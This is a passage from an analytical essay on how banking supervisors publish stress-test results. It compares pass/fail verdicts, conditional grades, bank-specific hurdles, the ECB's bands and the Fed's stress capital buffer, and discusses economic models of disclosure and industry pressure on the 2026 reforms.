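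Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz, in *Design of Macro-prudential Stress Tests*, study this combination for a banking system in which many banks may be exposed to the same risks and could run short of capital together. In the version published in 2023, the regulator can do better by testing in stages. Under some conditions, its best plan is to have banks raise capital as a precaution and then run a scenario that only the weak ones fail. Goldstein and Leitner reach a related conclusion, that in some cases the government should inject public money into strong banks as well as weak ones so that the market can't tell them apart.

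By contrast, the first US test, in 2009, named the ten banks that needed capital, but the government had promised to supply it to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Goldstein and Leitner think the main purpose of disclosure then was probably to convince markets that this guarantee was credible. A regulator without such a guarantee takes a bigger risk when it names weak banks.

### Four costs of publishing results

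Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, review the wider research and find four ways publishing results can do harm. It can stop banks from sharing risks, as in Goldstein and Leitner's model. It can push managers to make short-sighted decisions in order to pass the test. It can lead investors to put too much weight on public news and too little on their own information, which can cause runs. And it can discourage traders from doing their own research, so that supervisors learn less from market prices.

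Not all of these costs are reasons to publish only a verdict. Hiding the ratios would help with risk-sharing and perhaps with runs. But a verdict wouldn't prevent short-sighted decisions, since managers can aim at a pass mark too. Traders might do more research if the ratios were secret, but they might also treat an official pass as settling the matter.

Goldstein and Sapra still support publishing results, because they think it makes the financial system as a whole more stable. They want regulators to reduce the drawbacks through how they design the test and release the results. They also think publishing lets the public hold supervisors to account for the quality of their tests and for what they do about banks that fail, a benefit that the models of persuasion leave out.

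### Leaks, discipline, doubt and risk-taking

The case for a coarse verdict weakens quickly once its assumptions go. The 100 banks show how each failure works.

If all the numbers leak, investors stop funding the unsound banks that passed, and the number of funded banks falls from 80 to 40. A partial leak can have the same effect, because sound banks have a reason to publish their own results. If ten of them do, only 30 of the remaining 70 passing banks are sound, or 43%, and investors stop funding any of them. The other 30 sound banks then have to publish too, and again only 40 banks are funded. Goldstein and Leitner make the same point in their setting, where a strong bank that reveals its position ignores the harm to weaker banks that relied on being pooled with it. A regulator that wants to keep a verdict coarse may therefore have to forbid banks from publishing their own figures.

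A regulator may also want investors to discipline weak banks by refusing to fund them. If funding an unsound bank harms society, perhaps because the bank gambles with the money, then passing any unsound bank does harm and full disclosure is best. Goldstein and Sapra cite the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s, which had made fixed-rate mortgages and then had to pay more to borrow than they earned. Their accounts recorded the mortgages at original value, which hid the losses for years. Using market values would arguably have exposed the problem sooner and made it cheaper for taxpayers to fix. Keeping a weak bank funded makes sense when it needs time to recover, but it can be expensive when the bank is already insolvent.

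Investors may also doubt that the regulator is keeping to its rule. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it secretly passes every bank. A pass is then weaker evidence that a bank is sound, and if the regulator still passes 40 unsound banks, investors fund nobody. The regulator can make up for this by being stricter. If investors see a 10% chance of secret passes, it can pass 37 unsound banks and get 77 banks funded. If they see a 50% chance, it can pass 20 and get 60 funded. Above two thirds, investors won't fund a passing bank even if the regulator has passed only the sound ones.

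A regulator that allows for moderate doubt therefore loses fairly little from it. Removing the doubt is harder. The regulator could prove that it kept to its rule by publishing the numbers behind each verdict, but investors would then also see which passing banks are unsound. In the example, investors could instead count the passes, since 100 passes would expose a lax regulator and 80 would not. Real investors don't know in advance how many banks are sound, so when the Federal Reserve objected to no bank's plan in 2017, outsiders could not have told from the count whether banks had improved or examiners had become more lenient.

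Finally, a coarse rule can make banks less careful. Suppose funding is worth €90 million to a bank, and the 40 sound banks are sound only because each spends €50 million on being careful. With full disclosure, only careful banks get funded, so the spending is worthwhile. Under the coarse rule, a careless bank still has a two in three chance of passing. Being careful then adds only €30 million to a bank's expected gain, which is less than it costs, so the sound banks stop being careful. With no sound banks left among those that pass, investors fund none of them. To keep banks careful, the regulator could pass at most 44% of the unsound ones, or 26, which would reduce the number of funded banks from 80 to 66.

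Inostroza and Pavan's model and Goldstein and Leitner's basic model both omit this response because they take the strength of banks as given. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by Leitner and Williams, analyses the separate problems that arise when a regulator keeps the test's own models secret.

### What thousands of data points imply

The EBA published thousands of figures per bank in both 2014, when its stress test had a hurdle, and 2016, when it did not. In 2014, anyone could see which passing banks were close to the hurdle, so the verdict could not hide weak banks among strong ones. In terms of these models, the EBA was close to full disclosure in both years, so Europe did not have the benefits of a coarse verdict even before the EBA dropped the hurdle.

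The same is true of the Federal Reserve's quantitative objection. By 2013, as Goldstein and Sapra describe, the Fed was publishing four projected capital ratios for each bank, along with its projected income and its loan losses by type of loan. The models above don't support the old pass/fail regimes, because they apply only when the regulator withholds this kind of detail.

Full publication could still have been a mistake. On Inostroza and Pavan's assumptions, publishing precise figures for weak banks can set off runs that a bare pass would have prevented. Real figures are less precise than the bank strengths in their model, since a post-stress ratio is only an estimate. Insured depositors also have little reason to run. The models show that disclosure can be harmful, but not how often it has been.

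Who calculates the results also affects which of Goldstein and Leitner's cases applies. EU banks calculate their own, so they know them before the market does. In that case, the regulator usually needs more than two grades and may need to disclose something even in normal times. American banks don't know their results in advance, because the Fed calculates them. On this reasoning, a pass/fail verdict alone would suit the Fed better than the EBA, although American banks also know a lot about themselves.

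Supervisors do keep some information secret, such as each bank's Pillar 2 guidance in Europe and its capital planning rating in the United States. Goldstein and Leitner point out that during the 2008 crisis, the Fed published its stress test results but not the names of the banks that borrowed from its special lending facilities. Investors therefore couldn't single out a bank that took emergency loans, much as they couldn't single out an unsound bank that passed the test in the first example.

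## What lies between a bare verdict and a bare number?

A supervisor can add a grade between pass and fail, give each bank its own pass mark and then judge whether missing it matters, or sort banks into bands. The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the ECB have each tried one of these.

### A pass with conditions

The Fed could object to a bank's capital plan, let it through, or issue a "conditional non-objection", which allowed the bank to make payouts but required it to meet terms set by the Board. Until 2018 the Board used this grade only for weaknesses in planning and risk management, according to American Banker's *Tax law upends banks' CCAR stress test scores*. Bank of America received one in 2015 and had to correct the weaknesses and resubmit its plan (Federal Reserve, *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015*). Capital One received one in 2017 and had until 28 December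 to resubmit, as Fox Business reported in *Capital One Gets 'Conditional' Passing Grade on Fed Stress Test*.

In 2018, three of the 35 banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and State Street) finished below at least one minimum, and the Board gave all three a conditional non-objection. Four others missed a minimum at first but met it after adjusting their payouts. The table compares the three with two of those four, using figures from the Federal Reserve's *Quantitative Assessment Framework and Summary of Results*. The tier 1 leverage ratio ignores risk weights.

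| Bank | Ratio and minimum | Original plan | Adjusted plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Tier 1 leverage, 4.0% | 3.9% | 4.1% | No objection |
| Goldman Sachs | Tier 1 leverage, 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.9% | Conditional, payouts capped |
| Morgan Stanley | Tier 1 leverage, 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% | Conditional, payouts capped |
| M&T | CET1, 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.9% | No objection |
| State Street | CET1, 4.5% | 4.0% | None submitted | Conditional, must improve risk management |

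Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley agreed to pay out no more than the larger of what they had paid over the past four quarters and their yearly average over the past eight. A bank that paid $10 billion two years ago and $6 billion last year could pay up to $8 billion.

State Street got easier terms. It suffered large losses because the scenario assumed that each bank's largest trading partner defaulted. The Board told it to manage and analyse such exposures better, but announced no cap on its payouts. M&T started from the same CET1 ratio of 4.0% and had to adjust its payouts to pass.

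The Fed spared the three banks mainly because of a tax law signed on 22 December 2017, days before the date of the balance sheets used in the test. The law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made banks' stored-up tax deductions less valuable. A bank with $10 billion of past losses to set against future profits had expected to save $3.5 billion in tax, and now expected to save $2.1 billion. It had to write off the difference at once, although it would pay less tax on its profits for years afterwards. The Fed thought it unfair to fail a bank for a one-time loss that the stress did not cause.

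That argument covers only part of the effect. American Banker noted that the law also made it harder for banks to spread losses over several tax years, so they would recover less tax on their losses in later tests too. Senators Sherrod Brown and Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter, quoted in American Banker's *Fed's Powell has some explaining to do on stress test move*, that all 35 banks faced the same tax law, so it was unclear why Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley deserved special treatment.

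Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, defended the decision at a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Federal Reserve's Second Monetary Policy Report for 2018* (2018). He called the grade an "intermediate sanction" and said that an outright failure would have signalled that a bank's capital planning was seriously deficient, which the Board did not believe. He said the 2018 test was the most severe so far, with hypothetical losses $85 billion higher than the year before. He added that the banks had faced the same penalty as if they had failed.

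Powell's claim is partly right for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. An objection barred a bank from making any payouts without permission, but Fed officials said that banks that had failed on quantitative grounds in the past had been held to earlier payout levels. Warren told Powell that the decision gave the two banks' shareholders about $5 billion more than they would otherwise have received. Whether she or Powell is right depends on how much the Fed would have let the banks pay out after an objection. Powell's claim does not fit State Street, which had no cap.

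Powell was also wrong about the grade's history. When Warren asked whether the banks had to submit plans that would pass, he said the Fed did not require this with a conditional non-objection and had not done so the many times it had used one. But Bank of America and Capital One had both had to resubmit. The 2018 version was therefore milder than the earlier one, and it also applied to a new kind of shortfall.

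Mike Alix of the consultancy PwC expected an "early retirement" for the strict quantitative test, according to *Stress test results signal more flexible new-look Fed* (2018), a Reuters report reprinted in the Oman Observer. Art Angulo of the consultancy Promontory told American Banker that banks could now hope to avoid failing by citing special circumstances. He guessed that the Board had spared State Street because failing it alone would have drawn criticism.

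Euromoney's *Sideways* accused the Fed of favouring American banks, because the Fed objected that year to the plan of Deutsche Bank's US subsidiary. The comparison is weak, since the Board rejected that plan for poor data and controls rather than a capital shortfall, and the subsidiary's CET1 ratio never fell below 12.2% in the test. Euromoney also called the grade brand-new, but only its use for a capital shortfall was new.

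There is little evidence of how the conditional non-objection would have worked over time, because the Board used it for a capital shortfall only once before the stress capital buffer replaced the quantitative verdict. The Board also gave one to Credit Suisse's US subsidiary in 2019, but for weaknesses in its planning, with an October deadline to fix them (Federal Reserve, 2019).

### A hurdle for each bank, and a judgement

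The Bank of England publishes each bank's result beside a hurdle, but a bank that misses its hurdle does not automatically have to raise capital. In the first such test, in 2014, the hurdle was a CET1 ratio of 4.5% for every bank. The Bank said beforehand that there was a strong presumption that a bank below the hurdle would have to strengthen its capital, and that it might also ask a bank above it to do so.

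The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2014) reported that the Co-operative Bank's capital ratio fell to -2.6%, below the 4.5% threshold, and supervisors made it submit a new capital plan. Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds both stayed above the threshold, but supervisors judged that they too had needed more capital at the end of 2013, the test's starting date. They did not have to submit new plans because they had improved their capital position during 2014 and had firm plans to improve it further.

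From 2016 the Bank gave each bank its own hurdle, the general minimum plus a bank-specific requirement like the European Pillar 2 requirement. For the most systemically important banks, it also set a higher line that added their surcharge to the hurdle. Royal Bank of Scotland missed its hurdle that year and had to submit a new plan. In 2017 Royal Bank of Scotland and Barclays both cleared their hurdles but missed their higher lines. Neither had to do anything further, because both had built up capital since the end of 2016, when the test began.

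Each announcement therefore reported how the bank would have coped with the balance sheet it had at the start, and whether it now needed to do anything. Old balance sheets had also been a problem in the 2014 EU-wide test.

However, outsiders cannot work out the second finding themselves. They can see that a bank fell below a threshold, but they have to trust supervisors that the capital it has raised since is enough. The Bank later added the surcharge to the hurdle, so each bank had a single threshold. It has not had to defend many exceptions recently, because the large banks have been clearing their hurdles. In the 2025 test it asked none of the seven banks to strengthen its capital.

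### The ECB's four bands

To set Pillar 2 guidance, the ECB places each bank in one of four bands according to the largest fall in its CET1 ratio during the adverse scenario. The bands, introduced with the 2021 test, were originally divided at falls of 3, 6 and 9 percentage points. Each band has a range of guidance, and the bank's supervisors choose a figure within that range, or in exceptional cases outside it, based on the bank's circumstances.

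The lowest band carries guidance of 0% to 1% of risk-weighted assets, and the next 0.5% to 2%. More than half of the 50 banks in the 2021 EU-wide test would have landed in the second band and three in the highest, according to *EU banks get first taste of new stress test-driven buffer regime*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net.

The bands apply only to the numerical results. The ECB also assesses how well a bank carried out the test, and those findings feed into its view of the bank's risk management and can affect the binding Pillar 2 requirement. European supervisors respond to poor risk management through this requirement, whereas the Fed used to object publicly.

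A Banque de France presentation (2025) shows that after the 2025 test, average guidance fell from 1.3%, while total CET1 requirements and guidance stayed at about 11.2%. The ECB does not publish each bank's band, but a bank may. BNP Paribas disclosed that it was in the 0% to 1% band, lower than its previous one, according to *ECB Sets 2025 SREP Capital Bars*, a page on the news aggregator Particle.news. Investors may draw conclusions about banks that do not disclose their band.

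### Small cliffs at the edges

Two similar banks can fall into different bands. Suppose two banks each have €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and one loses 2.9 points in the scenario while the other loses 3.1. If supervisors always chose the middle of each band's range, the first bank's guidance would be 0.5%, or €500 million, and the second bank's 1.25%, or €1.25 billion. That 0.2-point difference would add €750 million to the second bank's guidance. If guidance instead rose by a quarter of a point for each point lost, the gap would be €50 million.

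More bands make each jump smaller but put more banks near a boundary. Suppose banks' losses are spread evenly between 0 and 12 points. With a single line at 6 points, about 8% of banks fall within half a point of it. With lines at 3, 6 and 9 points, 25% of banks fall within half a point of a line. If the estimates have a standard error of half a point, as in the earlier example, many of those banks could easily belong in the adjacent band.

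The ECB softens the jump by letting the guidance ranges overlap. Supervisors could set guidance of 0.8% for both banks in the example, since both bands allow that figure. They could even set higher guidance for the bank that lost less. Near the boundary between two bands, the outcome so depends mostly on the supervisors' judgement, and an outsider who knows a bank's band still does not know its guidance.

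The Fed's conditional grade also had cutoffs. JPMorgan Chase finished at 4.1% and faced no conditions, while Goldman Sachs finished at 3.9% and had its payouts capped. The lower cutoff was less clear. Morgan Stanley received the same grade as Goldman Sachs with a ratio of 3.4%, and the Board did not say how low a bank's ratio would have to be for it to fail. The stress capital buffer has no such jump in outcome, because its 2.5% floor takes effect at the point where the formula also gives 2.5%.

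### Why a certifier may prefer a few grades

Economists have found several reasons to use grades even if exact scores avoid these jumps. These reasons don't depend on preventing bank runs, and some fit stress tests better than others.

Profit is one influence on how much a tester reveals. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies a monopoly, such as a laboratory, that tests products for a fee. Sellers know the quality of their products, but buyers don't. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the laboratory publishes exact scores, a seller pays for a test only when its score minus the fee exceeds the price of an untested product. The laboratory does best with a fee of 25. Sellers with quality above 50 pay it, so the laboratory earns an average of 12.5 across all sellers.

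Suppose the laboratory publishes only that a product has been tested. Buyers assume the worst of any seller who refuses testing, so an untested product sells for nothing and a tested one for 50, the average. The laboratory can charge almost 50, and every seller pays. It earns four times as much this way, while telling buyers almost nothing. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. His result is a reason to be wary of commercial certifiers that are paid by the firms they assess, but it has little bearing on a supervisor that charges no such fee and makes its tests compulsory.

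*Grading Exams* (Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos, 2010) shows that coarse grades can get more effort than exact scores out of students who care about their rank and differ widely in ability. Suppose a strong student scores 80 without working and 95 with work, while a weak student scores 50 without working and 70 with work. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student ranks first either way, so neither has a reason to work. If the teacher gives an A for 90 or more and a B for everything else, the strong student has to work to rank above the weak one.

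A bank whose managers want to beat their rivals might likewise raise extra capital to earn a top grade. But this works only if nobody can see the scores behind the grades, and the EBA publishes every ratio.

Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, assumed a certifier that simply wants the public to know as much as possible. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and testing is voluntary and costs the seller 10 on the same scale. With exact scores, a seller with quality 20 gains nothing from being tested. It would get 10 after paying for the test, and untested products also sell for 10, the average of everything from 0 to 20. Sellers below 20 therefore skip the test, and buyers can't tell their products apart.

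The certifier can do better by giving all products between 10 and 20 a single grade, while still publishing exact scores above 20. A product with that grade sells for 15, which leaves 5 after the cost of the test. Untested products now range from 0 to 10 and sell for 5, so sellers in the graded group earn the same either way, and a slightly wider grade would make them prefer to be tested. Buyers learn more even though the certifier withholds some scores, because they can now tell products below 10 from those between 10 and 20.

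Large banks cannot decline a stress test, so this reason is weak for them today. It would have been stronger in 2011, when Helaba kept its result from being published. Even then, a coarser grade might not have changed the bank's mind, because it disagreed with the EBA about which capital counted.

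## Which format puts more pressure on the tester?

A pass mark gives the few banks near it a strong reason to dispute their results. A capital requirement that rises with the projected loss gives most large banks a weaker reason, but one that recurs every year. The American record fits this pattern only partly. Large banks were already disputing the Federal Reserve's models and scenarios when it still announced objections to their capital plans, probably because the test limited what they could pay shareholders under both formats.

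### What 0.2 points is worth

Suppose a supervisor could raise a bank's post-stress ratio by 0.2 points, perhaps by accepting its argument about losses on one kind of loan. With a 5.5% hurdle, this would change the verdict only for a bank whose ratio was otherwise between 5.3% and 5.5%. If banks' ratios follow a normal distribution with an average of 9.4% and a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier illustration, about one bank in 185 falls in that range. A test of 51 banks would include one such bank about every three or four rounds. Only that bank would gain from the extra 0.2 points, and it would fight hard for them because they would decide whether it publicly failed.

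Under the stress capital buffer, the same 0.2 points would lower the requirement of nearly every bank above the 2.5% floor, but a bank already at the floor would gain nothing. A bank above the floor with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $1.4 billion less capital. If shareholders' money costs it five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, it would save $70 million a year, enough to pay many lawyers and modellers to argue for the change.

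After leaving the Board, Tarullo counted how many of the 34 banks with a buffer were in each position (*Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, 2024).

| Year | At the 2.5% floor | Above the floor, up to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 7 | 11 |
| 2021 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 2022 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 2023 | 15 | 7 | 12 |

Between 18 and 21 banks a year therefore had a direct interest in a lower estimate. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were above 4% in all four years. The Fed runs the same equations for every bank, so one change to a model can lower many buffers at once. This gives banks a reason to argue together through their trade associations, whereas a bank just below a hurdle mostly wants its own estimate changed.

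If the format determines the kind of pressure on the tester, a pass mark should lead to rare but fierce disputes about individual banks, while the capital buffer should lead to constant technical disputes about the models.

### Six objections in 218 reviews

The Board reviewed capital plans 218 times between 2012 and 2019 and objected on quantitative grounds in six cases, the last in 2014. The fiercest argument about the pass/fail line came in 2018, when the Board let Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley through despite their shortfalls and senators accused it of special treatment. This fits the prediction that such disputes will be rare but intense.

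The penalty was also milder than the rule suggested. According to Tarullo, the Board let even the few banks that fell short before any payouts were counted keep paying the previous year's dividend.

But banks that never failed still cared about the estimates, which limited how much they could pay out. Suppose a bank starts at 9.0% and has to stay at or above 4.5%. If the Fed projects a loss of 3.0 points, the bank can pay out 1.5 points over the nine quarters. If the projected loss is 2.8 points, it can pay out 1.7. With $700 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference is again $1.4 billion.

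Banks pressed the Fed on these estimates. Tarullo recounts that in September 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that several large banks were considering a lawsuit over the stress tests. Later that month, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, whose members mostly had strong ties to banking, published the legal case against parts of the programme. In 2018 an employee of a bank trade association wrote that the Fed would have to explain why its scenario had share prices falling by 65% rather than 50% or 70%. The old regime also had a procedure for banks to question the accuracy of their results.

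All of this happened before the buffer existed, so the old pass/fail format had constant technical disputes too. The difference between pass/fail and graded results was smaller in practice than on paper.

### Deutsche Bank and the Court of Auditors

The European test has had neither a pass/fail verdict nor a formula since 2016, so it can show whether testers face pressure without them. In October 2016 the Financial Times reported that the ECB had let Deutsche Bank count the proceeds from selling its stake in Hua Xia, a Chinese bank, although the sale had not gone through by the test's cut-off date at the end of 2015. This raised Deutsche's post-stress capital ratio from about 7.4% to 7.8%.

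Both figures are well above the old 5.5% hurdle, so the concession would not have changed the verdict if the EBA had still issued one. But investors had worried about Deutsche Bank's capital for much of that year, so the bank still had good reason to want a better number. Dropping the verdict evidently didn't remove the motive to ask for favours.

The case is weaker evidence of pressure on the ECB because Deutsche Bank had agreed the sale in December 2015, and a ratio that left it out would have understated the capital the bank was about to have. But the EBA's method held every bank's balance sheet fixed at the end of 2015. An exception for one bank made its ratio harder to compare with those of the other 50, in the first test where the EBA was relying on the public to make its own comparisons.

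In a 2019 report on the 2018 stress test, the European Court of Auditors found that the EBA depended on the ECB and national supervisors to check the banks' figures and had too few staff to do much checking of its own. National supervisors also hold the votes on the board that takes the EBA's decisions. A supervisor can be reluctant to see its own country's banks do badly, because the result reflects on its past work and may cause trouble at home. The auditors wanted the EBA to have more control over the test. They also criticised it for leaving each bank's capital requirement out of the results, so readers couldn't tell how many banks would breach theirs.

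Supervisors would have the same conflict of interest with pass/fail verdicts, graded results or neither. The Fed avoids this conflict by running its own models, but that also makes it the only institution American banks need to persuade.

### Asking for a lower buffer

The 2020 rule lets a bank ask the Board to reconsider its buffer within 15 days of learning it. Five banks, including Goldman Sachs, did so that year, and the Board refused them all. In August 2024 it cut Goldman's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%, after deciding that some of the bank's past expenses were one-off costs that the projection should treat differently. This lowered Goldman's capital requirement by about $1.4 billion, on roughly $700 billion of risk-weighted assets. In September 2025 the Board cut Morgan Stanley's buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%, which lowered its requirement by about $4 billion on roughly $500 billion of risk-weighted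 assets.

Graded results should produce technical disputes like these. But there have been few, and the successful ones may just have corrected mistakes. For example, if the Fed counted a one-off expense as recurring, Goldman's first buffer was too high.

Even fair corrections can push requirements down, because a bank has no reason to appeal when its buffer is too low. Suppose the Fed overstates the losses of five banks by 0.3 points and understates those of five others by the same amount, so its errors cancel out. If the first five appeal and the Board rightly corrects them all, the average buffer ends up 0.15 points too low. The Board could prevent this by looking equally hard for errors that leave buffers too low, but it would have to find them without the banks' help.

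### From a petition to new rules

The larger dispute was about the models. In July 2023 the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two trade groups, petitioned the Fed to publish its models and scenarios in draft and take comments before using them. American agencies must follow this procedure, called notice and comment, for most rules. Tarullo noted in May 2024 that the Fed had not acted on the petition.

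In December 2024 the Fed announced plans to seek comment on its models and scenarios and to average results over two years. Bank associations still sued it that month. They argued that the Fed kept parts of the process hidden even though the test set binding requirements, and that it should publish the models and scenarios as proposals. Barr described the announcement as a response to the lawsuit, made partly in anticipation of it. If so, the threat of litigation influenced the Fed before any judge had considered the case.

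The Board proposed the averaging in April 2025 and proposed publishing the models and scenarios that October. Barr voted against both. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he calculated that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or some $115 billion. By the same arithmetic, lowering every bank's projected loss by 0.2 points is worth about $23 billion, many times what Goldman won in 2024. This helps explain why banks do much of their arguing through associations.

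According to the proposal, changes to another model, which projects a bank's income before loan losses, would largely offset the $115 billion. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the model would use the industry's own estimates of fees and expenses, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic over time. He also criticised the Board for measuring the effect against only two years of tests and for not trying to estimate how much banks would reduce their requirements by adjusting to the published models.

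Tarullo's main worry about pressure was what he called a "one-way ratchet". Banks would object to the parts of a model that overstate their losses and ignore the parts that understate them, just as they do with their own buffers. He accepted that economists without ties to the industry could also comment, and might find errors that banks would rather leave alone, but he expected well-funded bank lobbyists to outmatch them year after year.

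On 4 February 2026 the Board froze all buffers at their existing levels. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because the Board's own rules called for new buffers based on the 2026 test. He said the comment process was already causing the stagnation he had predicted. In a second dissent the same day, he objected to model changes that made the test less severe.

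The June results make the freeze look less like a favour to the banks. Their combined capital ratio fell by the smallest amount since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). If the Board had updated the buffers, many would probably have gone down or stayed at the floor. Barr was therefore defending the yearly update when it would probably have lowered requirements, at least on average. The small fall is not good evidence that banks had become safer, because the scenario and some of the models had also changed. Barr had called the proposed 2026 scenario one of the less stressful so far.

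### What the Board adopted in September 2026

The final rules of 30 September stayed close to the proposals, and Barr cast the only vote against them. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the Fed will seek public comment each year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two versions of the market shock, and the larger loss will count.

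The trading change shows that the banks did not get everything they wanted. With the other terms unchanged, taking the worse of two shocks can raise a bank's projected loss but not lower it.

From 2028, the Fed will average a bank's results from the last two years if the bank took the test in both. It chose that date so that the average would include only results from models the public had been able to comment on. It expects the changes to cut year-to-year movement in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

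Averaging alone would give roughly that figure. Each new two-year average replaces the result from two years ago with this year's, so the buffer changes by half the difference between them. If results vary by chance, those two years apart differ about as much as those from consecutive years, so the typical change in the buffer is about half what it would be without averaging.

For example, suppose a bank that pays no dividends has projected falls of 3.0, 5.0 and 3.6 points in three successive tests. Without averaging, its buffer would go from 3.0% to 5.0% and back to 3.6%. With averaging, it would be 4.0% after the second test and 4.3% after the third. But if the bank had really become riskier and its projected fall had stayed at 5.0 points, averaging would have delayed the full increase in its requirement by a year.

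Averaging also spreads out the gain from a single favourable estimate. An estimate that is 0.2 points more favourable in one test lowers the buffer by 0.1 points in each of two years instead of 0.2 in one. The total saving is the same, but no single result matters as much. A permanent change to a model is still worth the full amount, so banks should now care more about the models than about any one year's result.

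On 3 December 2026 the trade groups told the Ohio federal court that they were dropping the suit (Hill 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). According to CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, they said the Fed now discloses the models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, and that the averaging reduces large swings in requirements. They also suggested changes to how the Fed models income from credit card rewards, investment banking and wealth management.

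The Fed had asked for comments on that model in September. Fee income is part of the projection that Barr feared banks would push up, and the $115 billion offset depends on it. The lawsuit has ended, but the argument over the numbers continues through the comment process.

### The case for fairness and stability

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision since 2025, argues that the changes keep the test tough. 鲍 reports her as saying that a transparent, detailed and risk-sensitive test better assures the public that banks' losses and capital requirements reflect the risks they take. The title of the Federal Reserve's (2026) announcement mentions both public accountability and lower volatility.

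Publishing the equations makes the test fairer between banks. A bank that can't see them has to guess why its number is high before it can contest it, and a bank with fewer modellers is worse at guessing. The Goldman case shows how much money can be involved, since the Fed's treatment of some past expenses was worth $1.4 billion to that bank.

Tarullo opposes publication but makes a good case for stability. A shock to traded securities, like that of 2008, hits investment banks hardest, while the sudden shutdown of 2020 was worse for banks that mainly make loans. If the Fed tested these two shocks in consecutive years, some buffers would rise and others would fall even if no bank had changed its business. Banks would have to hold extra capital in case the next test raised their buffers. Investors might also not know whether a high buffer came from the choice of scenario or from real trouble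 at the bank.

Tarullo thinks this variation is how the test finds new risks, and that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Averaging is a reasonable compromise because it lets the Fed keep changing the scenario while softening the effect. Publishing the models is harder to defend as a way to reduce pressure, because a bank that has the coefficients can work out how much each one affects its result. That makes the next round of comments more precise and probably more frequent.

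### Cutting the link to capital

Barr and Tarullo both propose taking the test result out of the capital formula. Tarullo's 2024 proposal would keep the annual test but replace the variable buffer with a higher fixed one for large banks, starting from some average of past results. He would raise requirements further for banks with large trading businesses, because their buffers have been higher year after year. The Fed could then run four or five very different scenarios and change its models often, because doing so would not immediately change any bank's capital requirement. It could still use the results as evidence for changing the general rules or for ordering an unusually risky bank to hold more capital.

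His strongest example comes from the Fed. When the Covid-19 pandemic began in March 2020, the Fed had just started the first test to set the new buffers, using a scenario published a few weeks earlier. The economy soon became worse than the scenario. The rules allowed the Fed to update the scenario and make banks submit new capital plans, but it finished the test on schedule in June without doing so. The Fed also ran a simpler analysis of three pandemic scenarios, but the results did not affect any bank's buffer. In the two worse scenarios, several banks would have come close to their minimum capital. Under the old scenario, 16 of the 34 banks still received the lowest possible buffer.

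Quarles said there was no time to restart the test before the June deadline. Tarullo reads this as inertia, where staff and officials stick to an established procedure because they would have to defend any change. He says the Fed may also have wanted to let banks keep paying dividends, and that outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, so this is suggestive evidence at best. If the result had not set capital requirements, restarting the test would at least have upset fewer plans.

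Barr made a similar proposal in a 2025 speech. He said the 2020 buffer had moved the stress test away from supervision and towards regulation, narrowing the facts the Board could consider about each bank. He would keep a 2.5% requirement for most banks outside the G-SIB group and set a higher one for G-SIBs, tied to the risks in their trading. The Board would still publish each bank's results, but he argued that it would no longer have a legal reason to publish the models, because they would no longer determine a requirement.

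According to 鲍, a similar view comes from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. He thinks the Fed should stop setting capital with an "increasingly hollow" exercise and use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

The bank associations prefer to keep the link between test results and capital requirements and to make the models public. When they dropped their suit, they said the new rules would let banks plan their capital more sensibly and would help economic growth. Greg Baer, the president of the Bank Policy Institute, had argued in 2022 that a bank using its knowledge of the models is only adjusting to regulation, as any company does. Tarullo answers that a test covers only a few of the things that could go wrong, so a bank that knows the questions can do well without being safe. He expected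 banks to like ending the link if their fixed buffers stayed at 2.5%, which would cut requirements for the riskiest banks, and to oppose it otherwise.

The proposal has drawbacks, several of which Tarullo sets out himself. A fixed buffer fits each bank less well, so the Fed would have to require more capital overall to reach the same level of safety. Senior managers would give less attention to a test that didn't affect their dividends. If the Fed published a bad result and did nothing about it, members of Congress would ask why. And if it often ordered individual banks to hold more capital, the banks' lobbyists would turn their attention to those orders, which are less public than a buffer.

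Some of the pressure would also move to the writing of the fixed rules. In November 2026 the Fed asked a judge to dismiss a Better Markets lawsuit that accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to influence proposed capital rules (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The Fed called the suit premature because the rules are still pending. The accusation is unproven and isn't about the stress test, but it concerns the kind of rule that would replace the buffer.

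Decoupling would probably make disputes about capital rarer, and the Board would have to settle more of them in public rulemaking. But banks might not spend less effort on these disputes overall. The Deutsche Bank case suggests that banks would still press for better numbers, because investors would still read them.

### New leaders and new law

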